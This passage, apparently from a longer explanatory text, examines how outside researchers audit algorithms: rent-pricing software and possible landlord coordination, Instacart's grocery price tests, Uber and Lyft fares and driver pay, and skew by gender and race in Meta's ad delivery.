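Calder-Wang and Kim applied this method to YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO), two software products that recommend rents. YieldStar came from the property software company RealPage, which bought LRO in December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim searched archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out when each building's management company began using either product. They combined these dates with yearly rents and occupancy rates for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software.

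The software might simply help landlords respond faster to changes in demand. Landlords who set rents by hand may be slow to cut them in a recession, which leaves apartments empty, and slow to raise them in a recovery. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out how the predictions of this explanation differ from those of coordination.

| Comparison | If the software responds faster to demand | If it maximizes its users' joint profit |
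|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users charge less and have fewer vacancies | Users charge as much or more and have more vacancies |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users charge more and have more vacancies | Users charge as much or more and have more vacancies |
| Users in areas with more and fewer other users | Rents and occupancy differ in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower where there are more users |

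During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents than similar buildings nearby and filled more apartments. Coordination cannot explain that, so the software must have made rents more responsive to market conditions. After 2013, buildings that used it charged more and had more vacancies, which both coordination and responsive pricing predict. The pattern held when the researchers predicted each building's adoption of the software from the other cities where its management company operated.

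The comparison between neighborhoods suggests coordination. In nearly every year, a product's users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more buildings used that product. Strong local demand would have raised both. The number of nearby buildings that used the other product made no significant difference. But higher costs in neighborhoods with many users could also produce high rents and empty apartments, so Calder-Wang and Kim then tested conduct directly.

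The researchers used data from ten cities from 2009 to 2019. In their model, each renter chooses among apartments that differ in rent, size, age and quality. The model also uses census data on which households live in which kinds of apartment. They estimate that the median building would lose about 3.3 percent of its tenants if it alone raised its rent by 1 percent. If all the buildings in the data did so together, they would lose only about 1.3 percent. The researchers' main source of variation that affects markups but not costs was how closely a building resembles its rivals in age, class and number of bedrooms. They also allowed the cost of adding a tenant to rise steeply as a building fills up.

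The test produces a number that favors joint profit when it is above 1.96 and own profit when it is below −1.96. Before RealPage bought LRO, the number was 2.93 for users of RealPage's own product and 2.67 for users of LRO, with no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the purchase, it was 1.48 for all users, which is inconclusive. Calder-Wang and Kim attribute this to RealPage continuing to run the two systems separately.

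The test can show which of two theories fits better even if both are somewhat wrong, but it does not measure the weight *λ* precisely. Weights between 0 and 1 also fit better than 0, and for one of the two products the test could not distinguish a weight of 0.9 from 1.

In 2019, the joint-profit markup was on average $25 a month higher than the own-profit markup. That is less than 2 percent of the average rent of $1,431 in the ten cities. For the 4.2 million apartments that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate use the software nationwide, it would come to about $1.26 billion a year, although their paper gives $1.5 billion. In slides for a conference at the Federal Trade Commission, they give a markup of $53, which assumes that all users of both products coordinate with one another. They caution in the same slides that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

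These amounts depend heavily on the demand estimates. In the 2024 version of the study, the median building would lose 4.79 percent of its tenants after a 1 percent rent increase, according to a technical appendix by the Council of Economic Advisers (2024), which advises the US president. An owner of a single building maximizes profit when the markup, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by this figure. At the average rent, the revision from 4.79 to 3.26 raises that markup by about $140, from about $300 to about $440. Part of this increase cancels out when one markup is subtracted from another, but $140 is large compared with an estimate of $25. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the Council's own estimate of the cost to renters, used the 2024 figures. The Council aimed to isolate the effect of coordination and did not estimate the software's overall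 effect on rents, so its result does not independently confirm that landlords coordinated.

### Is there much to gain from coordination?

Doane, Froeb and two colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that the effect is small because apartment buildings are nearly full. A landlord who raises the rent can lose tenants to the building next door only if that building has vacancies. With average occupancy at 94.3 percent in February 2026, they say, landlords already compete only weakly and gain little by coordinating. They also argue that shared occupancy data can lower rents, because a landlord who sees that a rival has many vacancies will cut its own rent to compete. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

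Their argument gives a reason to expect low overcharges, but it does not show that the software maximized each landlord's profit separately. Low overcharges would also make the software's objective harder to infer. If the rents that maximize own profit and joint profit differ only slightly, a small error in the demand or cost model can reverse a test's result.

Doane and colleagues also point out that a landlord who rents an apartment today gives up the chance of a better-paying tenant next month, a hidden cost like that of selling a hotel's last room. Calder-Wang and Kim's model covers one period at a time, so it would include this hidden cost in the cost of supplying the apartment. That would distort the test's result only if the hidden cost varied with how closely a building resembled its rivals. Calder-Wang and Kim consider the model a reasonable approximation for long leases but advise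 against using it for hotels or airlines.

Pooled data also make rents harder to interpret, because landlords who learn more about demand from each other's records may charge different rents even if each pursues only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes to find the full range of costs that could explain the observed rents, whatever information the landlords had. If none of those costs is realistic, better information alone cannot account for the rents, and some threat of punishment must have kept them high.

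### Different programs with the same effective objective

Even if the conduct test is right, joint profit is only the software's effective objective. Calder-Wang and Kim did not see the code, and they list several ways it could have produced the same rents. The developers may have programmed it to maximize the users' joint profit. Programs working for different landlords may have learned to avoid competing, as in the laboratory experiments. Or the software may have been maximizing each landlord's own profit using an incorrect estimate of demand.

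A pricing program can easily misjudge demand. A building might charge $1,400 in a weak year and be 92 percent full, then charge $1,500 in a strong year and be 95 percent full. A program that compared the two years without allowing for the change in demand would estimate that higher rents don't drive tenants away, and would recommend charging too much. A similar error can occur when many buildings raise their rents at once. Few tenants leave, because the alternatives have become more expensive too, and the program may estimate that each landlord could raise its rent alone without losing many tenants.

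RealPage says its software uses rent data from many sources to estimate how sensitive demand is to price. Calder-Wang and Kim note that outsiders don't know whether it uses the sensitivity of demand for a single building or for all its users' buildings together. Using the combined estimate could make a program coded to maximize one landlord's profit set rents as if it were maximizing the profit of all of them together. Property managers also affect the final rents because they can reject the software's recommendations, although they reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of them.

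The results for LRO make the mechanism less clear. According to the Justice Department's complaint against RealPage, LRO did not need the same type and quantity of confidential data from competitors as YieldStar, yet the test favored joint profit for both. Coordination may not require much confidential data. Alternatively, the test result may reflect something else that users of each product share, such as costs missing from the model.

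The evidence that adoption changed prices is therefore stronger than the evidence about what the software maximized. An outsider can establish a price effect without knowing anything about the sellers' costs if the comparison groups are sound. She needs a model of how customers would have responded to other prices, and an assumption about what does not affect costs, to infer whose profit the prices served. She would also need to see the code to determine what the developers programmed the software to do.

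### What would a pricing vendor maximize?

When one vendor recommends prices to many competitors, its own business goal matters too. It earns fees from clients, who pay for the software if it increases their profit. Calder-Wang and Kim cite an argument by the economist Joseph Harrington that such a vendor should recommend competitive prices, because inflated prices would put off potential clients. They reply that coordinated prices could also help the vendor keep clients, since each client benefits more as more of its competitors sign up.

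Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, reviews models in which the vendor maximizes its clients' joint profit. The vendor can do this only if each client prefers to buy the software and follow its recommendations. A client who leaves can undercut the others, but loses the vendor's ability to adjust prices as demand changes. The better the vendor is at adjusting prices to demand, the more it can inflate its recommended prices before clients leave.

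The two online shops, which charge $4 each when they compete at equal speed, illustrate this. Suppose a vendor advises both to charge $5. A shop that follows the advice earns $75 a day. If it dropped the vendor while its rival still charged $5, it could charge about $4.38 and earn $76.56. Leaving fees aside, it will stay if the vendor's forecasts are worth at least $1.56 a day to it. At a recommended price of $6, the shop earns $84 by staying and could earn $90.25 by leaving, so the forecasts must be worth at least $6.25. A vendor with useful forecasts can therefore do more harm than one with nothing else to offer, and its clients have a legitimate reason to hire it whether or not it raises prices.

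Harrington proposes examining how prices change with the adoption rate, the share of competitors who use the software. If the vendor and its clients have agreed to coordinate, clients' prices should rise as more competitors join. Without an agreement, their average price should stay about the same. The higher rents that Calder-Wang and Kim found in neighborhoods with more users are consistent with an agreement. But a program that misjudges demand because its clients change their prices together could make that mistake more often as it gains clients, and prices would then rise with adoption even without an agreement.

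An auditor with access to the algorithm could hold demand fixed, vary the adoption rate and see how the recommended price changes. That would remove the uncertainty about local costs. Harrington notes that plaintiffs could do such an audit only after a court had ordered the vendor to hand over its algorithm, whereas a study of public prices could be part of the original complaint.

Competition authorities are acting before researchers have settled these questions. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to settle the Justice Department's case. The proposed terms require it to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software generates recommendations and to remove features that limit price decreases. Harrington reports that agencies in Brazil and Canada are investigating gasoline markets. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, in *AI and collusion* (2026), says there is no overall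 consensus on algorithmic collusion. It names only two field studies that support concern about it, the German gasoline study and Musolff's study of online sellers. The authority is nevertheless screening markets for such collusion, and uses the results alongside legal and economic analysis. In a 2016 case, two sellers of posters on Amazon had explicitly agreed not to undercut each other and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement, so the authority did not have to infer an objective from prices.

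## Can an audit tell why two people get different prices or pay?

Customers of a single shop can also get different prices, like the shopper and her neighbor who looked at the same headphones an hour apart. In September 2025, American volunteers compared grocery prices by checking them at the same moment on Instacart, an app for ordering groceries from supermarkets. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran the test with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a journalism organization.

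### The Instacart test

The researchers held five sessions, four by video call and one in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Each session covered one store (three Safeways and two Targets). They helped participants put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and take screenshots of the prices, without buying anything. 437 people sent in prices, but many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product or store, which left 193 to analyze.

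About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Prices for whole carts varied less, by about 7 percent on average, partly because people who saw high prices for most items sometimes saw the lowest price for others.

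At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every volunteer saw one of seven complete price lists. About a quarter saw a total of $81.24, nearly another quarter saw $83.82, and 5 percent saw $86.78. Everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Screenshot errors would be unlikely to produce whole matching lists, and so would a separate random draw for each item. If 15 items had two possible prices each, there would be 32,768 possible carts, and two volunteers would rarely see the same one. Instacart's software seems to have assigned each shopper a complete list.

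### Three explanations for the same prices

The software may have assigned the lists at random to measure how demand responds to price. It may have assigned them by group, for example charging more to people who live far from a competing store. Or it may have used each person's purchases to predict what she would pay, then given her the closest of the seven lists. An auditor cannot distinguish these explanations from one session, but each would produce different results if the auditor kept watching.

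| Explanation | One shopper over several months | Two accounts with identical traits and histories | Accounts that differ in one trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random price test | Pays more than others in some tests and less in others | Often see different prices | Same prices on average |
| Prices fitted to groups | Keeps paying more, or less, while she stays in the group | See the same price | Different prices if the trait defines the groups |
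| Prices fitted to individuals | Pays more or less as her own behavior changes | See the same price | Different prices if the software uses the trait |

The repeated checks have to span several price tests. A company may keep each shopper on one price list until a test ends, so that prices don't jump between visits. In that case, a week of daily checks would make a randomly assigned price look personalized.

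The best-known number from the Instacart test, a possible cost of about $1,200 a year, depends on which explanation is right. Groundwork Collaborative got it by multiplying the 7 percent spread by $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what a household of four spends on groceries in a year. A household would lose that much only if it always saw the most expensive list and would otherwise have seen the cheapest. If the lists were random and changed from test to test, the high and low prices would mostly cancel out. Instacart objected that the calculation extrapolated from short tests to a full year. The researchers had observed each shopper only once, so they could not show that anyone kept getting higher prices.

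The researchers checked whether prices differed by age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. If cart totals at each store had a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, comparing two equal halves of the 193 submissions would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 1 percent. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large gap between, say, men and women, but weaker evidence about small groups. Quartz reports that the Seattle session had 39 participants, so the 8 percent who saw the lowest total there were about three people. Pricing software could use everything a customer had bought, but the researchers' only question about shopping history was how often people used Instacart, and they asked it only in the Target sessions.

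Even a clear difference between groups does not show why it exists. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes how Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on the customer's area. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get higher prices, regardless of income. The company probably didn't set prices by ethnicity. It may have tested different prices in different neighborhoods and kept those that people accepted. If so, an audit that varied the customer's ethnicity but not the address would have found no effect, even though one group still paid more.

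Companies and their critics have long disagreed over such evidence. In September 2000, BBC News reported that Amazon's existing customers were paying more, and later that month Amazon issued a statement about random price testing. *Does everyone have a price?* (2025) cites both.

### What does a random price test achieve?

Suppose a supermarket pays $3 for a box of crackers and sells it for $4, and 100 of every 1,000 shoppers buy one. It earns $100 per 1,000 shoppers, but it can't tell from this what it would earn at $4.40. If 80 shoppers still bought them, it would earn $112. If only 60 did, it would earn $84. The store could raise the price next week and count sales, but demand might change for other reasons, such as a holiday. If it instead shows each price to a random half of shoppers during the same week, the two halves should differ only in the price they see, so the store can compare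 their sales to learn how demand responds to price.

A test like this gives up some profit now to earn more later, because at least half of the shoppers see a less profitable price. An auditor who assumed that each price was the most profitable for that shopper would infer differences between customers that don't exist. The Instacart volunteers could record what shoppers saw, but the company ran the tests to learn what shoppers bought.

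Instacart says the prices were random. It says it assigned customers to groups by product category and store, temporarily showed some a slightly higher price and others a slightly lower one, and used no personal, demographic or behavioral data. It told Groundwork Collaborative that ten retailers took part and that most customers saw the standard price. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) contrasts that last claim with the 92 percent of Seattle volunteers whose cart cost more than the cheapest one. Both can be true, because the standard price need not be the lowest. In the Seattle session, 62 percent of volunteers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and that may well have been the standard price.

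Instacart changed its account of the Target prices. It first said that retailers set and control their prices on Instacart. After Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart, Instacart acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge and had been testing how large that charge should be. The prices may still have been random, but Instacart set them.

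Random assignment also doesn't show how a company uses the results. Instacart says they show retailers where to invest in lower prices. The same results show where a store could charge more without losing many sales, and Instacart advertised that its pricing software, Eversight, could raise the extra profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 percent. A company that records shoppers' traits during a random test can also use the results to set different prices for different groups later. Gardner and Gedye note that Instacart's and Eversight's patents mention purchase history, age, household size and income. Instacart told them that the patents use deliberately broad language. Patents are poor evidence of what a company runs because they describe what it might build.

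On the whole, random testing explains the September prices best. It fits the small number of complete lists and the absence of differences between groups, and it is what Eversight was advertised to do. But the prices could still have been tailored to purchase history, because nobody followed the same shoppers through several tests. Nobody can do so now, because Instacart ended all item price tests on December 22, 2025, saying that they had left some people questioning the prices they saw. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company had offered the tests since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they affected.

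Shoppers at the same store now see the same item prices at the same time, according to Instacart's 2026 pricing principles, but the company still offers personalized coupons and discounts. A $5.00 box with a personal 50-cent coupon costs the shopper the same as a box with a personal price of $4.50. Auditors therefore need to record the price before and after discounts. The September volunteers did, and found that a bottle of ketchup cost everyone at one Safeway $4.99, while the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

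### Separating noise from personalization

Two people can also see different prices because of small accidents, such as one phone loading a page a second later. Researchers have developed standard controls for this. In their 2014 audit of shopping websites, Hannak and colleagues ran identical accounts side by side and used the differences between them to measure noise. In 2015, Chen, Mislove and Wilson placed simulated Uber customers across parts of San Francisco and Manhattan to see how prices varied with location at a single moment.

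Auditors have since had to rethink what counts as noise, because if a company runs random price tests, a difference between two identical accounts may be what the auditor is looking for. Companies also offer more through apps with access to a customer's history. A new test account has no history, so recent audits have relied more on real customers. One price can also have several causes. Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) notes that a price may combine a response to current demand, an estimate based on personal data and a discount.

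All of these problems appear in Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a 2026 audit of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. In March and April, 174 volunteers checked prices. Their checks included 30 routes that they priced remotely, generally within six minutes of one another. On those routes, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4 percent.

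Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) replies that rides requested at slightly different moments are different rides. Demand and the supply of nearby drivers change within seconds, and phones side by side can report different locations. The app holds a quoted fare for a while, so two screenshots from the same minute may show fares calculated at different times. Dozens of volunteers requesting the same ride could also have looked like a surge in demand. Uber adds that over 80 percent of pre-discount fares were within 5 percent of the median for their route, and that it does not personalize prices.

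Such accidents could plausibly explain small differences, but not all of the larger ones. At 8:26 one evening, 37 volunteers checked the price of the same Lyft ride in Atlanta. Before discounts, some saw $12.92 or $12.94 and the others saw $14.99. Continuous changes in traffic or location would more likely spread prices out than sort them into two clusters. But a sudden change in Lyft's estimate of demand or a random price test could produce this pattern.

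Discounts widened the gaps much more. After discounts, prices for the Atlanta ride ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. For an Uber ride in Phoenix, 18 volunteers saw base fares from about $55 to $60 in the same minute, a spread of 9 percent. Discounts widened that spread to 38 percent. Both companies acknowledge using personal data for promotions. Consumer Reports doesn't dispute their statements that they don't personalize base fares, and the data fit nearly uniform base fares combined with heavily personalized discounts.

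The median gap between the highest and lowest prices was originally 49.8 percent. Uber then matched the test data to its own records and found three volunteers' mistakes, such as a wrong address, and Consumer Reports removed the affected prices. A few errors can greatly change this kind of gap, so auditors should also report how far a typical price is from the middle. Uber could presumably use the same records to show which inputs made two quotes differ.

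### How Uber divides the fare

A ride-hailing company sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, and keeps the difference. In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied the change using data donated by 258 drivers, who were entitled under British law to a copy of the data Uber held about them. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

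Average hourly pay, counting the time drivers spent waiting for requests, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Without waiting time, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which could have many causes besides the pricing algorithm, such as Uber recruiting thousands of new drivers, as drivers told the researchers it had. Of the 114 drivers whose records covered both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

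Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company had said, but its median share rose to 29 percent. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. From 2020 to early 2022, Uber kept £8.47, before its other costs, for each hour a driver was on a trip. After the change, it kept £11.70. The mean share can stay the same despite such a rise because it counts every trip equally, whatever the fare. If Uber keeps 15 percent of a £10 fare and 35 percent of a £30 fare, its mean share is 25 percent, but it keeps £12 of the £40, or 30 percent.

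When Binns and colleagues grouped trips by Uber's share of the fare, the groups with larger shares had higher fares per minute and lower driver pay per minute. They conclude that drivers are worse off when they choose higher fares, but part of this pattern comes from grouping trips by share. Suppose fares are £18 or £22, pay is £14 or £16, and every combination is equally common. Uber's share is largest, at 36 percent, when the fare is £22 and pay is £14, and smallest, at 11 percent, when the fare is £18 and pay is £16. Grouping these trips by share would make high fares seem to go with low pay, although the two are unrelated. The data do show that Uber no longer splits every fare in a fixed proportion, and that drivers no longer automatically earn more when passengers pay more.

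### Does a larger share reveal a new objective?

A company's share can grow without any change in what its software maximizes. Suppose that a driver will take a certain trip for *r* pounds and that a passenger accepts a fare of *p* pounds with probability 1 − *p*/40. Software that maximizes expected profit from each request maximizes

(*p* − *r*)(1 − *p*/40),

so it charges (40 + *r*)/2. If *r* is 16, the fare is £28 and the company keeps 43 percent. If many new drivers join and *r* falls to 12, the fare drops to £26 and the company's share rises to 54 percent. If demand grows instead, so that passengers accept with probability 1 − *p*/48, the fare rises to £32 and the share to 50 percent. The formula for profit is the same in all three cases. A company that had previously sacrificed profit to grow could also increase its share by changing its objective, and its average share alone would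 not show which had happened.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. To isolate it, they would need data from comparable cities that adopted dynamic pricing at different times, or from a random group of trips that kept the old rule.

It is also unclear whether Uber fits pay to individual drivers. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Binns and colleagues trained models to predict pay from more than 60 details of each trip, such as distance, duration and time of day. A model trained and tested on trips from 2024 explained 89 percent of the variation in pay, about as much as similar models did for trips before dynamic pricing. This leaves limited room for pay to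 differ by driver. But distance and duration account for much of any driver's pay, so the unexplained 11 percent could still matter to a driver's income.

The researchers also report that models trained on earlier years predicted pay poorly after the change, and infer that drivers' old knowledge had lost its value. But a model trained on trips from 2019 explained 83 percent of the variation in pay in 2024, even though one trained on trips from 2022 failed completely in 2023. Some of the failures may therefore be due to unstable models.

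An American study kept the driver and route constant. Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver* reports that Len Sherman of Columbia University examined 120 pre-booked Uber rides taken over two years. The amount Uber charged for insurance and operations differed between nearly identical trips. Differences between drivers or routes can't explain this, but the rides took place on different days, so demand and Uber's own costs could have changed. In a wider analysis that Consumer Reports describes, Sherman used more than 50,000 rides from three drivers and found that Uber's share now exceeds half the fare in many cities.

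Uber says its average share of American fares is around 20 percent. The figure is that low mainly because Uber subtracts insurance, which it says made up 14 percent of an average fare in Colorado and 31 percent in California in late 2025. If Uber keeps $45 of a $100 fare in California and insurance costs $31, its share is 45 percent before subtracting insurance and 14 percent after. The insurance cost is partly an estimate, because Uber insures many rides through its own subsidiary and sets money aside for future claims. According to Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, these reserves grew from $6.7 billion to $12.5 billion in two years.

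Uber also objects that the drivers in Consumer Reports' test waited close to the passengers, so they earned little for driving to the pickup and Uber's share looked larger than usual. The objection is sound, but a separate analysis of ordinary trips in Oregon found that Uber kept 44 percent, close to what Consumer Reports had measured. Pickup distance therefore probably explains little of the disagreement, and the treatment of insurance explains much more.

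### A design that could separate the explanations

For shopping apps, an auditor could create several hundred accounts and give a random half of them a history of buying expensive brands and the other half a history of buying bargains. All the accounts would check the same store at the same moment, repeating this every few weeks for several months. If the first half saw higher prices on average, the purchase history must have caused it. If accounts with the same history saw different prices, the software would be assigning prices at random, as in a price test, or responding to noise. Differences due to noise should disappear when an account reloads the page, but those from a price test should last until the company assigns accounts to new groups.

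Such an audit would need to be larger than the Instacart test. If prices have a standard deviation of 4 percent, the auditor needs about 250 accounts in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 1 percent. Checking an account twice during the same price test adds little, because the list of prices will be the same.

Making the histories realistic is harder. Morosini and colleagues propose using AI agents as test users because agents behave less predictably than scripted accounts, but an agent would still have to spend money to build a regular customer's history. In ride-hailing, the auditor could also randomly vary how many accounts request a ride at once to measure how much the test itself raises fares. Auditing driver pay would require volunteer drivers, who could wait in the same place and record every offer, including those they declined.

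This design could show which traits change a price, but the auditor would also need to know the company's costs to learn why it uses those traits. Suppose frequent travelers pay $36 for a ride that costs other people $30. If both rides cost the company $24, its margin is twice as large on the frequent travelers, as we would expect if its software predicts what each group will pay. If the frequent travelers' rides instead cost the company $30, because they tend to request cars where few drivers are nearby, the margin is $6 for both groups, and the higher fare may only cover the extra cost.

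## What can an advertiser's experiments reveal about how a platform delivers ads?

Ad auditors start with more information than price auditors, who usually have to guess at costs that only the company knows, because Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published the general form of the score it uses to choose which ad a user sees. Anyone who buys ads can also run experiments on the platform's real users. An advertiser supplies the text and image, a budget, a target audience and an objective, such as getting clicks. The platform then chooses which members of that audience see the ad, a step called ad delivery.

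Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, Meta's software holds an auction among the ads that target that user, and the ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants. The quality score rates the ad's content, such as its image and text.

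Suppose a shoe shop and a driving school both target Ana and Ben. The shop bids $10 per click and the school bids $6. The software predicts that Ana has a 1 percent chance of clicking on the shoe ad and a 3 percent chance of clicking on the school's. If the quality scores are 0.02 for the shoe ad and 0.01 for the school's, the shoe ad's total value is 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12 and the school's is 6 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.19, so the school's ad wins despite the lower bid. For Ben, the two probabilities are reversed, and the shoe ad wins by 0.32 to 0.07. Each ad therefore reaches only one of the two people its advertiser targeted.

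Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them. According to Meta's developer page *Bidding overview*, the company calculates an "effective bid" from the advertiser's bidding instructions and the probability of the desired result, so even the bid can depend on a prediction. Advertisers see only totals, such as how many men and women the ad reached and how many of them clicked. They don't see any of the three terms.

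### Budgets, pictures and blank squares

Auditors call an ad's delivery skewed when the mix of people who see the ad differs from the mix it targeted. Skew in a single ad proves little about the platform's software, because more men than women may be online that day, or other advertisers may be bidding more for women. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in *Discrimination through optimization* by running groups of Facebook ads at the same time, for the same kind of audience, and changing one feature at a time. The time of day and rivals' bids then affect all the ads alike, so a difference in who sees them must come from the feature that changed. Most later audits of ad delivery use this design.

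To study competition between advertisers, Ali and colleagues kept the ad the same and varied its daily budget from $1 to $50. With very low budgets, over 55 percent of the people it reached were men, and with high budgets under 45 percent were. They conclude that other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses most of the auctions for them. An earlier field test of ads for science careers had suggested the same explanation. The ad's content can't explain the trend by itself because it never changed. But the researchers could not see rival bids, and the trend could also arise if the software predicted that men were more likely to click on this ad. A small budget would then go to men first, even if both groups cost the same to reach.

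They then kept the budget constant and varied the content, using one ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. When the ads contained only a link and a blank image, men made up 48 percent of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40 percent of the cosmetics ad's. Adding text and a headline made little difference. With pictures, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75 percent men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90 percent women. Swapping the pictures weakened the skew, and the cosmetics ad with a bodybuilding picture reached men and women about equally.

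Facebook's software might have identified what the pictures showed and predicted who would be interested, or it might have shown the ads to everyone at first and then adjusted delivery based on who clicked. The skew was there from the beginning, which favors prediction. When the researchers swapped the pictures of two ads that had been running for six and a half hours, the shares of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither group's click rate had changed significantly.

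Another test removed human reactions to the pictures. The researchers made five stereotypically male and five stereotypically female pictures 98 percent transparent, so people saw only a white square but software could still read the picture in the file. When the ads targeted users selected by random phone numbers, men made up 43 percent of the audience for the male pictures and 39 percent for the female ones. When the ads targeted all American adults, the figures were 58 and 44 percent. The transparent pictures had about the same effect as the visible ones. Since nobody could react to a picture they couldn't see, Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose who saw the ads.

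It is less clear where in the formula that classification entered. The researchers had to use an objective called "reach", which asks the platform to show the ad to as many people as possible, because under their usual objective Facebook increased the contrast and made the pictures visible. An advertiser who asks for reach isn't asking for clicks, so a prediction of clicks should not affect the estimated action rate. The skew may have come from the quality score, which Facebook then described as including how interesting or useful a given user would find the ad, but nobody outside the company could check this.

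### Ads for jobs

Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. To measure race, which Facebook doesn't report, they used North Carolina's public voter records. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then used Facebook's reports of where people saw the ads to infer race, counting a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black.

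In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached 85 percent women, and ads for taxi drivers reached 75 percent Black users. All the ads had the same budget and target audience. The racial figures are less certain than the gender figures because every job ad paired the same places with the same racial groups, so greater interest in taxi work around Charlotte would have looked like greater interest among Black users. The researchers avoided this problem with their housing ads by running each one again with the places swapped. Black users still made up 51 to 72 percent of the audience, depending on the ad.

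A platform could reply that lumber ads reach men because more men are qualified for the work. American employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defense by pairing jobs with similar requirements but different shares of men and women. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98 percent of Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women. They also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia with those at Netflix, where women hold a larger share of the technical jobs, and sales jobs at a car dealership with those at a jeweler.

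Each pair of ads ran three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook trials, the ad for the employer with more women reached a significantly larger share of women. Eight of the nine LinkedIn trials showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a small one in the unexpected direction.

The LinkedIn test was weaker. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from their county, and the site withheld the county for 31 to 43 percent of views. In one trial, women accounted for 54 percent of the identifiable views of the Instacart ad and 49 percent of those of the Domino's ad. With only 900 such views in total, chance could plausibly produce that gap. A trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 9 percentage points. LinkedIn's delivery of these ads therefore probably had no large skew, but it may have had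 a small one.

The first Facebook ads used the conversions objective, under which Facebook looks for people likely to take a step such as applying. Imana and colleagues then switched to the reach objective, which aims only for a wide audience. The gap between the two employers narrowed for all three kinds of job but remained significant in at least two of three trials for each. Part of the skew therefore seems to come from predicting who will respond in the way the advertiser wants. Imana and colleagues hold the platform responsible for the rest, because it appeared even when the advertiser had requested only a wide audience.

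The paired jobs rule out qualifications as an explanation for the skew, but not interest. Compared with men, women may be more likely to click on an ad for delivering groceries than on one for delivering pizza, perhaps because they know other women who deliver groceries. Software that predicted clicks perfectly would then produce the same skew. Imana and colleagues argue that the skew may still be illegal, because willingness to click is not a qualification.

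### From jobs to colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, adapted the idea to race. Black students make up 25 percent of enrollment at American for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted roughly half or more of their applicants. If Meta's software had learned from past recruitment, it would show the for-profit ads to more Black users than the public-college ads.

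It did so in all six trials, two for each pair with the places swapped. When the ads showed only a campus or a logo, the Black share of the audience was 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the for-profit college, and the difference was significant in five trials. The researchers then used ads from the colleges' own campaigns, choosing ones with a Black face for the for-profit colleges and a white face for the public colleges because these were more common in each college's advertising. The gap grew to between 9 and 13 points. This larger gap is closer to what real users experience, but it combines the effects of the college and the face.

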